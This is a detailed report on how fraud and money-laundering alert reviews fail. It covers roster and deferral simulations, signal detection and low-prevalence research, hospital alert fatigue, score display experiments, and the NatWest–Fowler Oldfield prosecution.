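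Coinbase, Block and Canaccord are not banks, but all three had to report suspicious activity under the same law. Coinbase and Block could count their unreviewed alerts. Canaccord's managers could not see the shortage in the same way, because employees had filtered the work down to what they could handle and, in two cases, fabricated the rest. U.S. Bank had no visible backlog either, because of its caps.

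### When an alert expires

Fraud teams have much less time to review alerts. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, carries about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and each is final within seconds. A bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the payment goes through. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims.

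*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system with 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million payments every 30 days. Simulated fraudsters typically move stolen money on within three minutes of receiving it. A model scores each payment, and a rule then passes it, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. In the main version, the rule blocks payments above a very high score and holds those above a somewhat lower one. Six analysts review the held payments in order of arrival, taking a median of six minutes per payment.

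The study compared two rosters with the same total hours. With analysts spread evenly over the day and night, 52% of alerts expired before anyone settled them. When the number of analysts followed the daily pattern of payments, only 2% did. The share of victims' money lost fell from 27% to 12%, compared with 78% if the bank did nothing. The even roster wastes hours because analysts who are idle at four in the morning cannot use that time to review alerts that arrive at midday.

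They also reduced the team and tried a second rule, which has no automatic blocking and raises its alert threshold as the queue gets longer. These are averages over ten simulated runs with the matched roster:

| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
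| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Under the fixed rule, losing one of six analysts raises the share of expired alerts from 2% to 19%. Part of the reason is probably that analysts who always take the oldest alert in an overloaded queue keep starting on payments whose time has almost run out.

With a full team, the fixed rule loses less money than the queue-aware rule because it blocks the most suspicious payments without using analyst time, but this advantage disappears with half the team. The queue-aware rule seemed to do better with four analysts, but Zeimarani and colleagues could not confirm this when they repeated the test on ten new runs. A bank that chooses its alert rule while fully staffed should check how the rule performs when several analysts are ill.

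The simulation has important limits. There is no public data on how long these reviews take or how accurate they are, so the researchers assumed both. In the simulation, analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review, but only 55% of the scams in which a fraudster persuades the victim to pay. The simulator closely reproduces the recovery rate for 2025, but not for February to April 2026. It also applies one rule to every institution in the country. The researchers ran the even roster only five times, though the difference is far too large to be chance.

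Most banks should also expect a smaller improvement than the drop from 52% to 2%. A team that already has more people on duty by day has less to gain. The 52% also applies to a rule that keeps raising alerts however long the queue is. Under the queue-aware rule, only 3% of alerts expired even with the flat roster. Still, a fraud manager needs only an afternoon to compare the roster with the times when alerts arrive, and any improvement requires no extra staff hours. Money-laundering teams would gain little, since their alerts do not expire in half an hour.

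### Assigning each case to a person or a machine

This section has so far assumed that any analyst can take any alert. Research on "learning to defer" instead tries to estimate, for each case, whether the model or a particular person is most likely to decide it correctly. An older and simpler approach passes a case to a human whenever the model's confidence is low, without estimating whether the human would do better.

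If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, the obvious assignment gives that analyst every case, which is impossible. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore include a limit for each person. Their method, DeCCaF, has three parts. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, and a second estimates the probability that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. If p(i, a) is the estimated probability that decision-maker a gets case i right, and A(i, a) is 1 if a receives the case and 0 otherwise, the solver looks for the assignment that maximises

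Σᵢ Σₐ p(i, a) · A(i, a),

where each case goes to exactly one decision-maker and each analyst receives no more than a set number of cases.

Assigning alerts as a batch can lead to more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. For example, two analysts each have time for one alert. Analyst A has a 95% chance of judging the first alert correctly and a 90% chance on the second, while analyst B's chances are 90% and 60%. If each alert goes in turn to the best analyst available, A gets the first and B the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving the first to B and the second to A raises it to 1.80.

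The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a model shared the alerts. Across six scenarios, which differed in the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five scenarios and about as good as random assignment in the sixth.

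*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test by an overlapping team, was less favourable. It simulated 50 analysts with daily limits and absences. The simplest method automatically declined the highest-scoring 5% of applications, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until everyone's time was used up, and accepted the rest. With the full pool of analysts, this method beat both methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes, and it cut the cost of errors by about 18% compared with the model alone. Predicting individual mistakes helped only with certain groups of analysts whose behaviour was easier to model, such as those who mostly followed the model's score. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate which analysts would miss one.

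These analysts are all simulated. The researchers took the correct answer for each case and reversed it with a probability that depended on the applicant's details, so the errors follow a formula that another model might be able to learn. Real analysts' errors may be less predictable. A bank would also need the correct answers to many past cases to estimate which analysts are accurate on which kinds of case. Fraud teams often learn these answers from victims, but money-laundering teams seldom learn them, and a system trained on those teams' past decisions might learn only which analysts agree with their colleagues.

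If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate also rises, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that the analyst has got worse. Alves and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. For now, a bank has better grounds for ranking the queue by risk and sharing it out at random than for matching cases to particular analysts.

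DeCCaF and the methods in *FiFAR* assume that an analyst is as accurate on the hundredth case of the day as on the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for fatigue. It counts the cases a person has already handled and sends more of the new ones to the machine as the person tires. FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue on four image datasets, which included tissue samples and everyday photographs.

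The tired people in these tests are also simulated. The researchers based the general shape of the decline, a short warm-up followed by a fall, on psychological studies and chose ranges for its size. In one collection, accuracy peaks at 80 to 100% and can fall to between 40 and 50% within a session of 200 images. The tests therefore compared FALCON with methods that assume constant accuracy, in a simulation designed to make accuracy fall. The images are unrelated to fraud, and a bank cannot use these results to work out how many alerts an analyst can review before the quality drops.

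## What repeated false alarms do to reviewers

A simulation can assume any rate of decline in accuracy, but real analysts may review alerts badly for several different reasons. The industry often groups these under alert fatigue, a decline in attention or care caused by a long run of mostly false alerts. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes the alert on the café owner who split up cash deposits. Any of these could be the reason:

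- The analyst was tired. It was the last hour of the shift, and the same file would have had a better review that morning.
- The analyst had seen the cash rule fire on dozens of shops that month, always for an innocent reason, and no longer really read such alerts (habituation).
- The analyst read the whole file but wanted stronger evidence, because so few of these alerts are true.
- The analyst had a daily quota and stopped before reaching the wires abroad.

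A break would help a tired analyst, and fewer repeat alerts would help one who has stopped reading them, but neither would help an analyst working to a quota. An analyst who closes an alert for lack of strong evidence may have made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, is a separate problem because it can affect a rested analyst on the first alert of the day.

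### How much evidence to demand

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study decisions like these. It distinguishes between a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell true cases from false ones) and their criterion (how much evidence they require before treating a case as true).

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence. If the pattern in a file is five times as common in true alerts as in false ones, its likelihood ratio is 5. Let p be the share of alerts that are true, F the cost of escalating a false alert and M the cost of closing a true one. Once the analyst has read the file, the odds that the alert is true are

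(p / (1 − p)) × likelihood ratio.

Escalating is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by M, exceed F. The analyst should therefore escalate when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

The first factor is 1 when half the alerts in a queue are true, and about 25 at the example bank, where precision is 3.85%. For the same costs, an analyst there should therefore demand evidence about 25 times as strong. This makes it rational for analysts to close some doubtful alerts, and a manager who treats every wrongly closed alert as a lapse of attention will misjudge them.

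To see how many mistakes this produces, suppose the strength of the evidence in false alerts follows a bell curve, and true alerts follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Given one true and one false alert, an analyst with this sensitivity would pick out the true one 92% of the time. The table shows what happens to the bank's 20,780 alerts if the analyst uses the best criterion for each ratio of costs.

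| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless escalation | Likelihood ratio required | True alerts closed (of 800) | False alerts escalated (of 19,980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 583 | 91 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 235 | 1,447 |
| 100 times | 0.25 | 36 | 7,581 |

If a miss is ten times as costly, the analyst closes 29% of the true alerts. With the same costs, the analyst would close fewer than 2% of the true alerts in a queue where half the alerts were true. If the analyst used that laxer criterion at the example bank, the bank would catch about 222 more launderers, but its investigators would get about 9,700 more false alerts. At four hours per alert, they would spend roughly 175 hours on false alerts for every extra launderer caught.

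Analysts may weigh errors differently from the bank. Investigators complain about needless escalations, whereas a wrongly closed alert may never come to light. An analyst who comes to treat both errors as equally bad will close 583 of the 800 true alerts. Yet 70% of that analyst's escalations would be justified, compared with 28% for a colleague who treats a miss as ten times worse. A bank that rewards analysts for the share of their escalations that are justified may therefore be encouraging misses.

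Tiredness and haste can make both misses and needless escalations more common, because the analyst takes in less of the evidence. If the distance between the two curves falls from 2 to 1.5 standard deviations, with a miss still counted as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, an analyst using the best criterion misses 44% of the launderers instead of 29%. Needless escalations also rise, to about 1,740. A stricter criterion alone would reduce needless escalations while increasing misses.

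### Experiments with rare targets

Most of the evidence on rare cases comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested volunteers on an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports an even larger difference among players of an airport-screening game. They spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

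Volunteers and game players have little at stake, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their real work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

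The radiologists could evidently recognise most of these cancers. But the two conditions differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was a clinic and the other was a study that the participants knew about. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study session, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the bell-curve model, a criterion strict enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses only from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the rise in misses may be due to chance, the setting or a loss of attention.

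Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets barely changed. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Most of the rare-target conditions had a target in 2 to 5% of trials, a range that includes the example bank's precision. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

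People who learned after every trial whether they had been right shifted their criterion much further than people who got no feedback. In some experiments where people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback, they shifted in the opposite direction, counting more borderline items as belonging to a category as it became rarer. Reviewing alerts is at least as much like this sorting as it is like searching a suitcase for a gun. Money-laundering analysts seldom learn the truth about a customer, so they might become more suspicious over time.

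Investigators can tell money-laundering analysts which escalations were needless, but nobody can tell them about the launderers they missed if the closed alerts are never reopened. This one-sided feedback should push analysts towards closing alerts, though that is only an inference from the experiments. Fraud analysts learn about some of their misses from victims.

Some of what looks like a stricter criterion may be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds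 wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target added little to most of their statistical models.

The researchers still concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect, because the statistical evidence was not clear-cut and two decades of earlier research pointed that way. The study also relied on participants to report their own mind wandering. But if inattention explains much of the effect, fewer of the misses are rational than the formula suggests.

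The evidence on tiredness is weaker. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that many older vigilance experiments used signals that vanished after a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An alert also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read real mammograms. A bank therefore has little basis for assuming that accuracy collapses after a certain number of alerts, though this doesn't mean it can ignore long shifts.

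A bank analyst, unlike a radiologist, must combine evidence from several systems and decide whether a customer's explanation is plausible. The reason for demanding stronger evidence of rare events is arithmetic, so it applies to both jobs. But rarity may not increase misses by the same amount in both. The effect varies even within medicine. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was too easy.

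### Attempts to reduce the misses

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. None of these measures removed the effect. The failure of enforced waiting suggests that giving bank analysts more time per alert will not by itself stop them from missing rare cases. More time may still help an analyst whose quota leaves no time to open the whole file.

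Becker and colleagues had more success with extra targets. They had 102 students search 250 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them, without giving feedback. The students found more of the Ts in these original displays when the researchers added 50 test displays that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. A single block of 50 test displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well as test displays spread through the task.

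In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O. The more often one letter appeared in the test displays, the better they got at finding it. Eye tracking indicated that their gaze was drawn towards shapes that resembled the frequent test target. They did not seem to inspect more items or lower their criterion for reporting a target. A bank that planted examples of structured cash deposits in its queue might therefore get better at finding structuring but not, say, false invoices.

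Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. But according to the title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases "Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening", in which two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried several remedies, and that only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped. False alarms also rose in the Wolfe study.

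Telling people that they are missing too many targets can also increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked volunteers with no medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some of the volunteers that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a later experiment, explaining the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. Asking people to sign a pledge to do their best helped in a letter search but not with mammograms.

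### Repeated alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, overdue tests and other problems, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One was overload, meaning that doctors get too many uninformative alerts to sort through, and the other was habituation, meaning that people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

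A study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. For each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, they were 10% less likely to accept a reminder.

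The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, although habituation would predict a fall. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the alert.

The finding about repeat alerts is the most useful one for banks, because their monitoring rules also flag the same customers again and again. It supports merging or suppressing repeat alerts rather than just giving each analyst fewer customers. But the researchers measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether those decisions were correct, and a doctor who dismisses the same warning four times may be right each time. Clinicians who receive many repeats may also differ from their colleagues in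 other ways that affect how often they accept alerts.

Other hospital studies, with weaker methods, had similar results. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also a review, 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects, and staff sometimes switched the alarms off.

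Research on analysts in security operations centres, who watch company networks for intruders, would be easier to apply to banks than research on doctors. These analysts work through queues of alerts in much the same way as bank analysts, whose job is to review alerts and who must give at least a short explanation to close one. A hospital alert interrupts someone who is trying to treat a patient and can be dismissed with one click.

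### What researchers have seen in banks

No published study appears to have measured how the share of true alerts that bank analysts miss changes with the number they review. The direct evidence comes from observation, interviews and surveys, which can show what hinders a good review but not how many launderers a bank misses as a result.

For *Banks as security actors* (2022), Bosma spent three months at a major Dutch bank studying how banks look for terrorist financing. People in the sector sometimes called alert handling "clicking away false positives", which suggests boredom or cynicism. Many analysts worked in teams that saw only one type of customer or alerts from one type of rule. This builds expertise but also makes it easy for analysts to become habituated to false alarms.

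The analyst Bosma watched, however, checked company registers, looked up addresses on Google Street View and asked herself whether the customer's behaviour made sense, rather than simply clicking through alerts. She recognised one account's lack of fixed expenses as a sign of laundering. Several times she could get no further because the money had come from an account at another bank, whose records she could not see. Another analyst wanted to look into a company's board member but had only a common name to search for, because the database that allowed searches by account number was not working properly.

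Even a fully alert analyst would have had trouble getting answers to some questions, because only the customer could answer them and analysts depended on colleagues in commercial departments to ask. One analyst said these colleagues were reluctant to ask. If a relationship manager thought there was nothing to worry about, the inquiry usually ended there.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* draws on 23 interviews at a European bank in 2020 and 2021, with investigators and the people who planned their work and built the models. Coordinators tracked how many alerts each investigator closed and escalated, and investigators had tight deadlines. Alerts came in batches, and one investigator described the risk that staff would be needed for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and idle for the rest. The same team could be rushed one week and bored another, which an average workload figure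 would hide.

Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,497 specialists and interviewed nine for *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*. They found that experts often relied heavily on their organisation's established procedures, sometimes at the expense of their own judgement, and that fear of repercussions discouraged independent decisions. The survey covers far more people than the two bank studies, but it is about how experts assess risk in general, not how they work through a queue of alerts.

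### When the score influences the review

The European bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tested a model that rated alerts as high, medium or low risk and showed investigators the rating. One investigator said the rating "influences me quite a bit". Another worried that a low rating would bias people towards closing the alert. The researchers concluded that investigators would put little effort into low-rated alerts and more into high-rated ones. They based this on what people told them and measured neither effort nor errors.

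Analysts are sometimes right to let a score influence them. Suppose the example bank labels as "high" the 5,595 alerts that would also pass its stricter threshold, and the remaining 15,185 as "low". The first factor in the formula is then about 8 for a high alert and 75 for a low one, so an analyst should demand about nine times as much evidence before escalating a low alert. Automation bias begins when the analyst also gathers less evidence. If the analyst never opens the café's wire transfers because the label says "low", they have no evidence to weigh against the label and the model's mistake goes uncorrected. The bank may then train its next model on that decision.

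Capacity planners used the scores to decide which alerts should go first and wanted to keep them, though one planner did not know what the scores meant. The researchers suggested either hiding the scores from investigators or explaining them better. Hiding them seems simpler, since planners could still use them to order the queue.

Automation bias may be more of a danger in systems that produce few false alerts. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a new system for finding money mules raised the share of productive alerts from 61% to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Analysts said that summaries written by a language model reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. At that rate, someone who confirmed every alert without reading the file would be right almost nine times in ten. Some of the improvement could also come from analysts agreeing with the model's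 case against a customer, if they read it before deciding. Their comments on effort don't show whether this happened.

### Poor data, training and incentives

Some of this evidence suggests that analysts make bad decisions because of bad data, too little training and the wrong incentives rather than fatigue, and that any sensible person would do the same in their place. The interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* lend this view some support. Hospital staff connected fatigue with alerts that came at the wrong moment, were irrelevant to their role or lacked useful information. One staff member said that poor alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them.

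Several failures described earlier also fit this view. The Canaccord employee who gave up on a daily report lacked training and did not know what to look for. Coinbase hired its contractors to work through the backlog, so they had not spent years reviewing false alerts there. Haste and inexperience more likely explain their failed quality checks. The dead ends Bosma observed came from problems with data and with cooperation between departments.

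But poor data can't explain why the radiologists, who were trained specialists and saw the same images in both conditions, missed more than twice as many cancers when cancers were rare. Nor can it explain why people miss a letter T on a clear screen. Rarity probably has its own effect in banks too, which better records would reduce but not remove. Incentives matter in both explanations because they determine how seriously an analyst takes each kind of error.

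A bank deciding what to fix first has a stronger case for better data and better access to customers than for shorter shifts. The direct evidence for these changes is qualitative and comes from few banks, but they would help analysts whether or not they are tired. Removing repeat alerts also has reasonable support. Raising the alert threshold just to spare analysts some false alerts is riskier, because the bank would certainly miss the launderers who fall below the new threshold, while the remaining reviews may not improve.

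A large bank could measure the effect of workload alone by adapting the method of Evans and colleagues. It would plant disguised past cases with known outcomes in the queue and randomly vary how many alerts each analyst received. To reliably detect a rise in misses from 30% to 40%, it would need about 350 planted cases at each of two workloads. For a bank with 20,780 alerts a month, planting these 700 cases over a year would raise the share of true alerts only from 3.85% to about 4.1%, so they would still be rare.

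## How a review is done, recorded and checked

Most alerts are false, so an analyst who closes every alert will usually be right. Because a fast review and a careful one can reach the same decision, judging a review requires looking at how the analyst reached it. The café alert from the beginning shows the difference between a fast review and a careful one.

### One alert, two reviews

The monitoring rule flagged nine cash deposits totalling $84,600 in three weeks, when the café normally deposits about $9,000 over that period. The reviewer therefore only has to determine whether anything the bank knows about the business explains the extra $75,600.

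A careful analyst starts with the most likely innocent explanation, a busy spell, and works out what else would have to be true. At $10 a customer, the café would have served 7,560 extra people, or 360 a day. Card sales and spending on coffee and milk would also have risen, but the account shows neither increase. The owner might keep deposits under $10,000 because an insurance policy limits how much cash staff may carry, but that wouldn't explain where the money came from.

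| | Careful review (25 minutes) | Poor review (4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the café's trade explain $84,600 in cash? | Is a café a cash business? |
| Evidence | Account-opening file, six months of transactions, card sales, supplier payments, wires, the previous alert and its reason | The list of deposits and the outcome of the previous alert |
| Innocent explanation | Busy spell: tested against card sales and supplies, and rejected | Busy spell: assumed |
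| Decision | Escalate | Close |
| Written reason | "Cash nine times the usual level. Card sales and supplier payments unchanged. Nine deposits under $10,000 at four branches. $70,000 wired to a new payee abroad; no foreign suppliers on file. Not checked: source of cash, owner of payee." | "Cash business. All deposits below reporting limit. Previous alert closed. No concerns." |

Almost everything in the poor note is true. The café does take cash, and an analyst did close an alert on it last November. But that alert covered one week of a street festival, when card sales had also doubled. And the fact that the deposits are below the reporting limit is a reason for suspicion.

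The careful analyst would have been right to close the alert if card sales and milk purchases had risen ninefold and the wires had paid for a roasting machine, with a matching invoice. The note would still have been useful, because the next analyst could check whether the same explanation held.

### What the analyst should see

To do the careful review, the analyst needed to be able to see the customer's expected activity, the full account history and the reason for the earlier closure without asking a colleague. It is less clear whether analysts also benefit from seeing a model's score or an explanation of it.

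Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested this with three professional fraud analysts and 1,300 real purchases from an online retailer. All the purchases had scores in the middle band, where the model was least certain. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they did not. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, generated the explanations.

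| Information shown | Purchases | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 45 seconds |
| Data, score and explanation | 300 per method | 57–60% | 43–50 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster and less accurate. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so 51% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

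The result depended heavily on the design. The researchers had chosen purchases so that half were frauds, far more than the analysts saw in their normal work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), with the same three analysts and this band's real fraud rate of 15%. They used 500 purchases for each version of the screen and let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

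This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. The analysts declined fewer honest purchases, but they caught about 49% of the fraud with or without the score. Most of the time saved probably came from fewer escalations. The researchers added 600 seconds for every escalation, and the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which alone would save 22 of the 28 seconds.

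Accuracy is a poor measure here. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the professionals were with any version of the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and a wrongly declined purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. The loss was 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a small difference that could be due to chance.

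Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not improve their decisions. The analysts felt better informed, though, and were sure of their decision 27 to 36% of the time with explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. To check whether the content of the explanations mattered, the researchers also showed some made of randomly chosen facts and others made of irrelevant facts, such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts noticed that these explanations were poor but did about as well with them as with the real ones.

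The three participants are too few to represent their profession. They always saw the data-only version first, so practice may explain some of their later speed. Neither experiment involved money-laundering reviews, which take minutes or hours. The study of the money-mule detector described earlier did not measure whether written summaries reduce analysts' mistakes.

The experiments still give a bank good reason not to buy an explanation tool just because its analysts like it. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant facts came first and analysts had less to scan. A bank could test this by randomly assigning alerts to the old and new layouts and comparing both missed cases and review time. It could also show the score only after the analyst had recorded a provisional view, though neither experiment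 tried this.

### NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

Good evidence on the screen will not help if analysts rely on someone else's account of the customer instead. This happened at NatWest, a large British bank, with Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford. When the company opened its account in 2011, its relationship manager predicted sales of £15 million a year and wrote that the bank would not handle any cash for it. Over five years, the company deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash, some of it in black bin bags. At its peak, it deposited £1.8 million in cash a day.

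The bank's staff sent 11 internal reports about the company, and its software raised 10 alerts. NatWest did not file a single suspicious activity report on Fowler Oldfield until the police told it about their own investigation in June 2016. The FCA's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty to a prosecution by the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, goes through the flags one by one. These are seven of them:

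| Raised | What was flagged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Software: large cash deposits | Second-level reviewer closed it as "already reported", because a colleague had looked into a staff report on the cash |
| April 2014 | Cash-centre staff: round sums, many Scottish notes | Reviewer closed it on the relationship manager's word |
| May 2014 | Software: large cash deposits | First-level reviewer doubted the manager's explanation; second-level reviewer accepted it |
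| July 2014 | Software: possible VAT fraud | First-level reviewer called the cash "very excessive"; second-level reviewer closed it because a staff report was awaiting review |
| September 2014 | Cash-centre staff: many Scottish notes with a noticeable smell | Reviewer accepted the manager's explanation |
| December 2014 | Branch staff: £25,000 in Scottish notes | Reviewer relied on the manager's earlier answers |
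| March 2015 | Cash-centre staff: more Scottish notes | Reviewer relied on the manager's earlier answers |

In April 2014 the relationship manager assured a reviewer by email that the company's activity had "pretty much been consistent throughout", but its cash deposits had risen from £148,760 in November 2013 to £1.87 million in April. The reviewer of the April staff report asked him sensible questions, including whether he had seen paperwork to support so much cash. He forwarded his earlier email with further reassurance but no paperwork, and she closed the case.

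In the autumn he said the Scottish notes came partly from Scots who had bought gold because they were worried about the independence referendum of September 2014. The reviewer found a newspaper article about such purchases and was reassured by it. The article supported the claim that Scots were buying gold, but not that they were buying it from this company. The cash centre had also reported that the flow of Scottish notes fell soon after it questioned the manager in June, three months before the vote.

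The July alert got no real review. The staff report that supposedly covered it was about payments to another company, and the person who handled that report never mentioned the alert. "Already reported" could simply mean that a colleague had raised a concern inside the bank, so it was wrong to assume from it that the authorities knew.

Investigators asked the relationship manager for an explanation in only six cases, but they reused his answers in many others. He had an interest in keeping the customer, which by 2014 brought in more than twice the fees of any other client in the Bradford region. The bank's internal inquiry found no evidence that he knew of any crime, but that interest could still have made him a poor source on whether the customer was laundering money.

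The working conditions made it harder to challenge him. Most of the cases went to a new office at Borehamwood, near London, where most analysts were new to the bank or to this kind of investigation. Until February 2015 they could not open the customer's file or see its risk rating, which the bank had wrongly lowered from high. The sentencing judge, Cockerill (2021), found in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* that many staff put closing alerts within 30 days ahead of investigating them thoroughly. The bank's process required investigators to examine only what had happened since the last closure, so each reviewer could conclude that little had changed while the total grew to hundreds of millions of pounds.

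An internal review in 2017 was less critical. It found that the manager's answers had been credible and that the investigators had followed the process. However, two first-level reviewers doubted the explanation at the time, when the pattern was harder to see and they had less information than their seniors could have obtained. Both times, a second-level reviewer closed the alert.

The wrong closures also weakened the monitoring. In late 2015 the bank was receiving 9,000 alerts a month but could work through only about 6,500, because its software allowed just 70 users at once. It switched off rules that had led to few or no reports to the authorities. According to the FCA, nobody knows whether the bank considered that poor investigations might explain why there were so few reports. One of the rules it switched off in January 2016 had raised three alerts on Fowler Oldfield. From then until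 September, when its accounts were frozen, the company paid in another £131 million through the cash centres.

Mrs Justice Cockerill fined NatWest £264.8 million after the first criminal conviction of a bank under Britain's money-laundering regulations. In March 2025 a court jailed four men for between 10 years and 11 years 8 months over the laundering, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Four people jailed for one of the largest money laundering cases* (2025).

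### Whether to record a decision not to report

The regulator could trace who had closed each alert on Fowler Oldfield, and why, because the investigators had left notes. In the United States, the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, as FinCEN and four other regulators confirmed in October 2025. FinCEN had encouraged banks to do so since 2006. If a bank does keep a record, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex cases.

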